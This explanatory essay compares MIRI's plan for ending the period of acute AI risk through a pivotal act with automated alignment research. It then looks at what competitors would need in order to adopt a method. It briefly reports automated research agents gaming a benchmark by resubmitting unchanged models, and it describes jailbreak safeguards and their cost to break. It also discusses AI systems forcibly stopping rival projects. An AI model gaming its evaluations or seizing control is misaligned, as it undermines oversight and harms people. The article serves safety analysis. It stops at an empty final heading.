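# The gap between solving alignment and ending the period of acute AI risk

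## Two plans for advanced AI and where each one ends

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned chatbot may flatter users or invent answers. Many researchers fear that a misaligned system far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Alignment is a technical problem, and most writing on it treats it as one. But several developers are building advanced AI at the same time, and a method that one of them discovers doesn't affect the others' systems until they use it too.

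The acute risk period is the time during which some project could cause a global catastrophe soon after learning to build sufficiently advanced AI. It ends once no project could do this. A pivotal act is an action that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, and it usually requires advanced AI. Stopping every dangerous AI project in the world would count, but most useful work on AI safety does not meet this strict definition. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do most or all of the research on aligning more capable AI systems.

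Two plans have developed around these ideas. Both use advanced AI to address the danger it creates, so it is easy to mistake one for a version of the other.

### MIRI's backward chain

The older plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2017) set it out in the "Strategic background" section of a fundraising appeal that December. The institute's staff worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, asking for the most likely way it could come about and repeating the question until they reached something a person could do today.

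The top of the chain is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI admitted that it could say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like. Anyone who rushes to lock in one idea of the best future will probably make mistakes both in imagining it and in carrying it out. The next link is therefore a stable period in which people can first gain the knowledge and judgement they need to decide. Some of the hardest alignment work also belongs to that period, including the full alignment of autonomous AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a single system as capable as a person in every domain).

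The acute risk period has to end before a stable period can begin. If AGI carries a significant chance of existential catastrophe over the next few decades, people will have to settle the long-term future under severe time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made that way to have catastrophic results. MIRI thought ending this period would take a new technology, and it saw several plausible candidates. It thought the likeliest way to get one soon enough was to have early AGI do the science and engineering, because it expected AGI to arrive before any other tool that could end the danger. It also thought that if developers could run early AGI safely at all, having it do a fairly small set of concrete tasks would be enough to end the acute risk period.

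This chain of reasoning leads to what MIRI called a "minimal aligned AGI". Some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do the least alignment work they could get away with and then deploy at once, but "minimal" refers to the system's capabilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it no more capability than it needs to end the acute risk period. Each added capability is one more thing to align and one more place where the system can fail. Limiting capabilities is not meant to replace other safety work, because a good plan should still work, or at least fail harmlessly, if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. A reader asked beneath the post whether a team could leave a known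 flaw unsolved and simply keep the system too small for the flaw to show. The reply was that a team that has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a very bad position, and that a more promising design would not even search for solutions its builders do not want.

MIRI wanted such a system to be built by a project with a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, and with strong security, closed research and what it called trustworthy command. According to a later explanation under Bensinger's post, trustworthy command partly meant that non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete a code base or abandon the project. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions. The developers would also have to understand their system well enough to account for all of its AGI-grade computation, piece by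 piece. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years, so leading researchers would have to steer towards understandable designs from the start.

Calling this list a plan is slightly generous. After at least two people read it as MIRI's own programme, Bensinger explained that it described what the staff would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well. MIRI was not trying to build AGI. It worked on the last link, the choice of designs, and has since turned towards policy. Other routes to a good outcome, according to a footnote, were less probable but still worth some of the world's effort. Still, the list has the form of a plan, and knowing how to align an AI is a step partway along it. In the steps above it, somebody has to build the system, use it to develop the technology, and use the technology to end the danger.

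### The automated alignment researcher

The second plan starts from a problem in alignment research. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that current alignment techniques depend on human supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. That stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, which Leike and Sutskever expected to happen with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

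Their solution was to build an AI that does alignment research at roughly human level, scale up its work with vast computing power, and align more capable systems step by step. AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

The first automated researcher would have to be aligned, and the team proposed three steps to achieve this. It would first develop a training method that gives a useful signal on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, partly by having AI systems help judge other AI systems' work. It would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal structure. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it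 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that it is solved. OpenAI also said that managing the risks would require new governance institutions, and it promised to share its results with other developers. However, the four-year goal covered only the core technical challenges.

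The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and moving them elsewhere. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's computing power every year or nearly all of it in the last year. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to their claims, but Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team published some work, including experiments in which a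 weaker model controlled a stronger one. OpenAI has since dissolved a second group, the mission alignment team, and moved its seven employees to other teams (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). OpenAI had created that group in 2024 with the broader job of promoting the company's stated mission.

The idea has done much better than the team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could do safety and alignment research too. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported the company's estimate that its AI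 agents do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar reason for automating alignment research. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

The study behind Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence so far that part of this works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on small open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked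 the score and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The study also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A monitor also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The larger limit is that the agents needed a benchmark to test their methods against, so this approach does not work for failures that nobody can yet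 measure.

Some parts of alignment are more like that than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments from conceptual research on what developers should aim for and how to measure it, and from direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. When direct work succeeds, it improves the system being worked on, whereas successful research produces knowledge that other developers have to adopt before it improves their systems.

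Researchers disagree about whether automation can do the harder parts of alignment research at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI-produced research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident. Even if the research succeeded completely, the problem of other developers would remain.

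### Knowing how, and being safe

Suppose one developer's automated researchers work out how to align very capable AI, and the evidence satisfies the experts, as OpenAI's footnote required. The second plan is then complete, because somebody knows how to build safe AI. MIRI's plan still has steps left, because the acute risk period it aims to end lasts until nobody can build catastrophic AI any more. Until then, a competitor that doubts the new method or finds it too slow can keep training systems as it did before.

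Few people at the leading companies now defend the second plan as sufficient by itself. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's current chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on that essay, concludes that Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers, along with voluntary slowdowns and agreement on the pace of development. Those additions are attempts to deal with the other developers, which the research programme alone does not do.

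The two endings are easy to confuse. One reader of MIRI's text took the acute risk period to be the time when people do not know how to align AI, and thought the stable period would begin once the theory was mature. Bensinger disagreed, using the deliberately modest example of "strawberry alignment", in which developers could trust an AGI to safely carry out a limited task as hard as putting two cell-for-cell identical strawberries on a plate, but not to run the future. He wrote that working out how to do even this would not be enough to end the acute risk period, because people would still have to apply the knowledge, build an aligned AGI and use it for a pivotal act. He still considered the technical problem the main obstacle, and thought humanity would have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing if strawberry alignment were solved. Those odds could be as low as ten per cent,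 so even on his view a great deal could still go wrong after the discovery.

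## How a pivotal act is meant to end the danger, and whether a research breakthrough would count

In MIRI's 2017 chain, a developer uses an aligned AGI to end the danger from every other project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has described how that step might work and which achievements count as a "pivotal act". His definition excludes most good research, but one of his examples is a research project.

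### One task inside a short lead

Yudkowsky laid out the mechanism in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The scenario starts when a project builds AGI that it could scale up to a dangerously superhuman level. Yudkowsky expects that, at best, only a very few actors will have such a system for the next three months to two years. During that time, they can all decide not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world. Once many actors have the code, any one of them can scale it that far. Before that happens, somebody in the leading group has to use AGI for a task that keeps the world safe from the latecomers.

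The task should be as narrow as possible, for the reasons MIRI gave, but it has to be powerful enough to stop everybody from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's stock example is to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not propose doing this. Aligning machines that operate in the open world would take a huge amount of work, and he told Ngo he had an easier task in mind, which he did not name. The example shows how much power the act needs and how far it lies outside acceptable politics.

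Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his estimate of three months to two years, and he was already assuming that many socially difficult things had gone well. The rest of the plan depends heavily on this estimate, because a team with two years could test its system and choose its task with some care, while a team with three months would need to have most of the work done already.

Using a weak AI for the task, or no AI, would be much safer, but Yudkowsky believes this would not work. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes his argument and largely agrees with it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). A "pivotal weak act" would have to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, using an AI so limited that it is harmless whatever its goals. Yudkowsky believes that no such act exists. The other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable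 as the project trying to stop them. Overcoming them therefore takes a system that can do things its builders could not work out for themselves, and the builders can no longer rely on that system's weakness to keep it safe. He gives the example of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. This might improve public debate, but Facebook's AI laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

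Part of this argument is that nobody has managed to name a weak act, which is thin evidence that none exists. The point about evenly matched opponents is better, but it applies only to developers who must be stopped against their will, and it assumes that the danger must be stopped at its source. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that a pre-emptive act is necessary only if attacking is easier than defending. If nanotechnology, for instance, made it just as easy to build reliable defences, building them would make at least as much sense as striking first. A hostile superintelligence would then look for another weapon, so the defenders would need an advantage against every weapon it might choose.

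### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. His definition appears in *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he helped create. According to the page, researchers have used the term since late 2021 for good events that "upset the current gameboard" by settling a win or drastically raising the probability of one. The corresponding bad event is an existential catastrophe.

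Yudkowsky calls this a "guarded" definition because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, but a researcher would rather write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, a much easier problem that the researcher knows how to finish. The researcher can still argue that the paper is relevant because unemployment could slow the world economy, which could make countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but truck drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on economic growth, and growth is only one of many influences on peace. Yudkowsky describes such an achievement as an input into "a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. Its effect on the outcome is probably small compared with theirs, even if it is not zero.

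Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate which events count as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for catastrophic ones, and the other cards are lesser AI systems. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently prevented any ace from appearing would matter enormously, though it would not necessarily be good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though dealing continues. A card that slowed the deal by 1%, removed one ordinary card, or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be pivotal, although Yudkowsky calls the last of these highly desirable.

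Arbital sets no threshold between one percentage point and eighty, but it lists some borderline cases, including a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. It also lists events that clearly don't count as pivotal, such as curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. These would be great achievements, but they would leave every AI project in the world as able to cause a catastrophe as it was before.

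An act can also be pivotal without ending the acute risk period. In the card analogy, the joker ends the period because no more aces can appear. A deck with 90% red aces has much better odds but does not end the period, because the next ace could still be black.

### Fifty researchers with eight centuries a month

One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is a research project. In it, an AI can design and build molecular machinery, but its builders have prevented it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed. They use the device to upload fifty researchers, who then think 10,000 times faster than anyone outside. Yudkowsky counts the upload as a pivotal act even though it stops no rival project and the researchers still have to solve the alignment problem, which they might fail to do.

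At 10,000 times normal speed, each uploaded researcher would live through about 830 years during one month in the outside world. Even the shortest lead in Yudkowsky's estimate, three months, would give each of them 2,500 years. They could check every result many times, whereas without uploading, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Nobody else would have uploads, so the fifty would not be just one input among many.

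What counts here is their speed relative to their rivals. Suppose that solving alignment takes *W* years of work, each step depending on the one before. The leading team works *s* times faster than normal, and its rivals will have dangerous AI in *L* years. The team finishes in time if

*W* / *s* < *L*.

If the problem needs a century of work (*W*) and the lead (*L*) is three months, the speedup *s* has to be more than 400, which the uploads manage easily. If the rivals speed up their own research by the same factor, their dangerous AI arrives after *L* / *s* years. The condition then becomes *W* / *s* < *L* / *s*, which reduces to *W* < *L*, the same condition as with no speedup, and a century of work does not fit into a three-month lead. Real research would not speed up so evenly. Building more capable AI takes chips and long training runs, and if these slow the rivals down more than they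 slow alignment research, the alignment team gains some advantage.

Present-day automation is much closer to the race between equals. OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, which implies about four times as much work in total as the researchers do alone. That is far less than a factor of 10,000, and it measures the quantity of work, not how quickly one line of thought advances. The same kind of agent can also help build more capable models, so it shortens the time available as well as the time the work takes.

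In the 2021 debate, Ngo proposed research as the pivotal act, suggesting that they discuss an AI that would "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He argued that anyone able to do that safely should first use a lower level of alignment to perform some other pivotal act. Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems might be safer than pursuing outcomes in the world, and Yudkowsky answered that every output of a powerful AI has effects in the world. He did not deny in this exchange that sufficiently fast alignment research would be pivotal.

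Without the speed advantage, a breakthrough can pass the test only by changing what developers build. If every developer used a new method and it worked, the share of red aces in the deck might well rise from 10% to 90%, which is Yudkowsky's own example of a pivotal card. But if only the discoverer used it, and the discoverer would have built one in ten of the aces, even a perfect method would raise the share only from 10% to 19%, a valuable improvement that still leaves most of the aces black.

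The card game also makes the discoverer's position look better than it is, because dealing stops at the first ace. That is accurate if the first superintelligence prevents all others. But if a developer builds an aligned system and leaves its competitors alone, the competitors keep building their own. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd) predicts that there would then be a growing number of AGIs that can improve themselves.

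*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (Barten) argues that because the leading laboratories apparently do not intend to perform a pivotal act, aligning an AGI would create a lot of value without reducing existential risk, and that people who want to reduce the risk should work on regulation. This goes too far, because the first AGI could itself cause the catastrophe, and aligning it removes that danger. Barten is right that the danger from everybody else's systems remains.

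By the same test, the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found for reducing ten measurable failures are one contribution among many. Developers who adopt them may get better-behaved models, but the methods do not give anyone centuries of extra time or affect developers who ignore them. A complete solution to alignment would be a far larger contribution, but it would have the same limitation if nobody else used it.

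### How much time the act would buy

The GPU example shows why an act that stops every rival might not keep them stopped. *We should think about the pivotal act again* (Barten, 2025) asks what would prevent people from building new chips after an AI had melted the old ones. It argues that people who did not understand the reason for the ban would rise up against it, so the AI would have to suppress them indefinitely. On this view, supporters of a pivotal act against hardware have left the need for this suppression unstated.

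Barten would have an aligned superintelligence demonstrate what it can do without harming anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off. People could then choose to regulate AI. This avoids the suppression but gives up the guarantee, because governments that have just seen such power might want it for themselves. Johannes Mayer, who writes about AI alignment, had raised this problem about a related suggestion, in which a misaligned AI tries to take over the world, narrowly fails, and frightens the major powers into a ban. He thought each government might conclude that others were rushing and that it could do a better job, and he put the chance of a lasting ban at probably less than 10%. An aligned AI that explained the danger would be more persuasive than a failed attack, but it would still have to convince every government capable of building a successor.

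*Shutting down all competing AI projects* (Cederborg, 2024) argues that even an act that permanently removes rivals can leave the winners under time pressure. Thomas Cederborg imagines a team that has found a way to make its members more intelligent. They keep improving the method and, as a precaution, try each new version on only a quarter of the team. Eventually they build a limited AI that uploads them all and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. By majority vote, they can launch a far more powerful AI to shape the future, or take away the vote of members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

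Then the newest and most capable members realise that the latest version has changed their values. Because the others could find out at any time and exclude them, their only chance of protecting their new values is to persuade everyone to launch the powerful AI soon, before anyone has properly examined its intended goal. Cederborg argues that such goals can hide serious flaws. Parliamentarian CEV (coherent extrapolated volition), a published proposal for combining the wishes of all humanity, gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for years.

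Cederborg admits that every added detail makes the story less likely, and offers it as a counterexample for anyone who is sure that nothing like it could happen. In a simpler version without uploads, an electorate needs a two-thirds majority to launch the powerful AI. Supporters of one goal have that majority now, but their share is shrinking, so they have a reason to launch the AI before they fall below two-thirds.

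One reader objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another pointed to the example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which Arbital's page counts as a pivotal act even though it doesn't guarantee ample time. Cederborg agreed to change the post's title, which had used the term. Arbital's wording supports the second reader, since a drastic rise in the chance of a win is enough. Cederborg's main point holds under either definition. The group that removes its rivals still has very powerful AI, and the acute risk period has not ended as long as that group could cause a catastrophe through haste or a quarrel among its members.

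### When knowledge itself would be enough

*Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023) comes closest to making research count. Mayer complains that people treat the term as another name for letting an AI take over the world. He defines a pivotal act as anything that takes humanity out of the danger zone and leaves it able to flourish. By that definition, eating ten bananas in a minute would count if it kept anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI. He argues that preventing misaligned AGI requires a great deal of control over the world, but that no single institution or machine has to hold it.

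His example is an easily understood article that spreads everywhere and explains alignment so well that a reader could hardly build a misaligned AGI by accident. Its author needs only an internet connection. Once it has spread, control is distributed across the brains of all its readers, none of whom will make the fatal mistake.

A reader asked whether this would still work if somebody wanted to destroy the world. Mayer answered that it counts as a pivotal act if the contents reach everyone who might accidentally create a misaligned AGI, now and in the future, and if none of them wants to create one on purpose. Even if some of them did, he thought such widespread understanding might still produce enough support for effective regulation.

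Under these assumptions, the article clearly passes Arbital's test without giving anyone a speed advantage. But Mayer has assumed the difficult part. A real research result reaches only some developers, and those it reaches may understand it without acting on it. His two categories, accident and intention, also leave out an important case. A developer who understands both the method and the danger, and doesn't want a misaligned AGI, might still find the method slow or expensive and risk an unaligned system because a competitor is close behind. More understanding would prevent some of these gambles, but the competitive pressure would remain.

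Another reader disliked the term "pivotal act" because it suggests that one action has to eliminate the risk. If AI develops over months or longer, people and AI systems will probably take many actions that gradually reduce the risk. Mayer replied that any sequence of steps can be named and treated as a single action. "Upload a human", for example, covers many steps spread over a long time. In his view, a pivotal act has to save humanity with very high probability but doesn't need to be sudden. This definition is coherent, but it makes "act" a rather misleading word and doesn't specify who should take the steps.

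### Critch's pivotal processes

Critch agrees that humanity needs to make a large change of direction to become safe, but he objects to getting the whole change from one laboratory, state or AI system. He instead favors what he calls a pivotal process, in which many different people and institutions each bring about part of the change.

Critch gives a simplified example he calls an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to accept for the sake of argument that the result would make the world safe, because he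 is interested in how people would get there.

Critch believes that a distributed process is both safer and easier than a pivotal act, and that it can change the world piece by piece. A laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's chips frightens its competitors, who then hurry to carry out their own pivotal act first. It also has to employ people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its head would have to worry that one of them might take a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a private idea of the greater good. Critch does not predict that a distributed process will succeed, and he acknowledges that it involves "a ton of coordination problems".

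Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the essay that the immune system sounds less frightening than melting GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would operate the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how scary any such measure is. Another reader, who had worked on secure hardware and software, asked what a system in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Firing a pulse weapon into another country's territory would look a lot like a missile strike.

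Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed processes as an option but did not want people to shun the idea of pivotal acts. He argued that each additional actor gives a plan another way to fail or stall, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without this. If the first AGI could destroy the world within a few years, red tape that slows the most careful project makes that project less likely to do harm but makes the world less safe. He gave a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, it will be saved through processes.

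A critic of Bensinger's view gave pivotal acts about the same odds. The critic thought Yudkowsky's definition keeps people from considering a measure that has, say, an 80% chance of making a further 20% of AI developers take safety seriously each year. Several small shifts like that could add up to a safe world, although none would be decisive by itself. The two traced their disagreement partly to how abruptly they expected AI to change. Bensinger thought AGI would be a new kind of invention whose dangers arrive suddenly and leave time for only a few decisive moves. The critic expected AI to develop more smoothly, leaving time for gradual steering to work.

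Critch's distinction addresses the concern about one laboratory seizing control, but not Yudkowsky's questions about enforcement. A distributed process still has to either stop developers who refuse to take part or make their systems harmless. However, alignment research has a more plausible role in such a process than in the pivotal-act plan. A method that fails Arbital's test by itself could be an essential part of a process in which developers adopt it and governments restrain those who do not.

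MIRI has since moved towards a solution that needs many governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would regard only an effective international treaty shutting AI down as a political success. Anyone proposing such a treaty would have to answer the question he put to Critch about countries that refuse.

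## What other developers must do to adopt an alignment method

Critch's distributed process requires many developers to change how they build AI, including those that did not help discover the alignment method. A developer has adopted a method only if it uses the method in the systems it builds and continues to do so.

Five things have to happen for a competitor to adopt an alignment method that another laboratory discovered. The discoverer has to disclose the method, and the competitor has to understand it well enough to reproduce it. The competitor then has to accept the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Outsiders have to be able to check that the competitor uses the method. Finally, the method has to stay in place when somebody modifies the model or publishes its weights. A developer that could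 build dangerous AI is a holdout if any of these steps fails.

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, a given competitor adopts the method with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Nobody knows the real odds, but even with these fairly generous ones, about four in ten competitors would be holdouts.

### Disclosure and selective sharing

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it described "contributing to alignment and safety of non-OpenAI models" as an important part of its work. The promise was generous to competitors but vague. It didn't specify when OpenAI would share results, which ones it would share, or when it might withhold them. OpenAI disbanded the team before it produced a result valuable enough to test the promise.

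If only one company knew how to build trustworthy agents, it would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has also set out a safety reason for secrecy. He imagines a careful company that is about to build transformative AI and has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. He still wants this company to share a good deal, including evidence about how large the risk is, where misalignment comes from, and which methods work. Even a careless developer might change its training after learning how such systems fail.

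Karnofsky expects knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI to overlap often with knowledge of how to make AI powerful. Competitors can also learn how capable the leading systems have become from evidence about the size of the danger. He therefore recommends selective sharing. A company can share information that mainly makes AI safer with everybody, and decide case by case whether to share dual-use information with developers it considers cautious. It should certainly not give an incautious developer the weights of a powerful unaligned model, which that developer could deploy without much further work.

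Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI systems do what people want, but the method also turned language models into commercial products. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A developer that shared the method with a competitor for safety reasons would also have given it a large commercial advantage. An automated alignment researcher would be even harder to share, because a system that can do good alignment research can probably also work on making AI more capable.

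Selective sharing would give the least help to the developers that a careful company trusts least, which are also the ones most likely to build something misaligned. Karnofsky leaves open who would decide which developers are cautious. If the discoverer decides, it will be judging its competitors, perhaps including companies in a rival country. The plan works best if the essential part of the method adds little capability, because the discoverer can then publish it, but nobody can know whether that is the case before the method exists.

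The United States faced a similar choice over whether to share the locks on its nuclear weapons. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. But the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share the technology with China, and the Bush administration withheld it from Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the government's experts wanted to offer it because they considered Pakistan's arsenal especially vulnerable to terrorists, but other officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistan received helicopters, night-vision equipment and training instead.

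Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied these decisions, argues that a great deal depends on how complex the technology is. One side can explain the idea of a lock in a conversation, but sharing an advanced lock built deep into a warhead requires experts from both countries to work closely together and exchange unwritten know-how. Likewise, if an alignment method is a simple change to training, one published paper might be enough for other developers to adopt it. If it relies on details of the discoverer's own systems, the discoverer would have to reveal much more than the method.

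### Reproducing the result

Even developers that give away their models usually withhold what another laboratory would need to repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A competitor could use an aligned open-weight model as it is, without repeating the training, but a developer that wants the most capable system will train its own and will need the training process to do so.

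Some methods are easy to repeat, including those found by the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. But that study used small models, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the Chinese company's latest model in the three-trillion-parameter class. A method that still works after a modest increase in model size may fail after a far larger one, and a competitor would have to pay for a large training run to find out.

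The competitor also has to believe the result. If automated researchers produced the method, even the discoverer's own staff may only partly understand it, and its rivals have less reason to trust it. Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable them. If an American laboratory offered a Chinese one an alignment method, or vice versa, the recipient could have the same suspicion about a training procedure too complicated to inspect. However, automation should also help here, because a competitor with its own AI researchers can have them repeat the experiments and look for traps. Reproduction may therefore become easier even as the methods become harder to understand.

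### What the method costs

Developers need no persuasion to adopt a method with a negative alignment tax, meaning one that makes their products better. They adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback for this reason, and no regulator had to require it. Adoption is harder when a method makes a system safer but also slower, more expensive or less useful.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much computing power safety methods add and how many ordinary requests they make a model refuse. In January 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for attempts to get around its safety rules, known as jailbreaks. The filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they needed 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later Anthropic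 had a version that needed only about 1% more computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Automated researchers should be good at making this kind of improvement because it is a well-measured engineering problem.

Training a model to be safer can reduce its performance more than filtering its inputs and outputs. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. Training a model on short, direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered its reasoning accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. Training on longer examples that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only about 7 points but left much more of the harmful behaviour in place. No competitive developer would accept a 30-point loss in its main product. However, these were early experiments, and a company with more resources could probably do better.

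Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of a recent commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Some of that loss was intended, but it also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need many of the same skills as attackers. The model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, a modest loss of capability in return for modest protection.

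All three cases are about preventing misuse, so they are imperfect guides to the tax on aligning a superintelligent system, which nobody can measure yet. They do show that there is no single alignment tax, since its size depends on the method, how much safety a developer wants from it, and how long researchers have spent reducing the tax.

Developers may find delay harder to accept than extra computing costs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A method that added four months to the development of every model could therefore erase a leading company's whole advantage over a free competitor.

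Developers have also left affordable precautions unused. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested, under identical conditions, how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already run in their products. At least one competitor had found each defence affordable, so neither lack of knowledge nor prohibitive expense explains why the weaker models lacked them.

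A company's willingness to accept the burdens of an alignment method also depends on whether its competitors accept them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by themselves if their systems became too dangerous. Some companies had made the pledge conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers saw an industry-wide attitude that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This attitude is understandable from each company's position, but it may lead every developer to forgo an alignment method that each would adopt if all the others did.

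### Checking from outside

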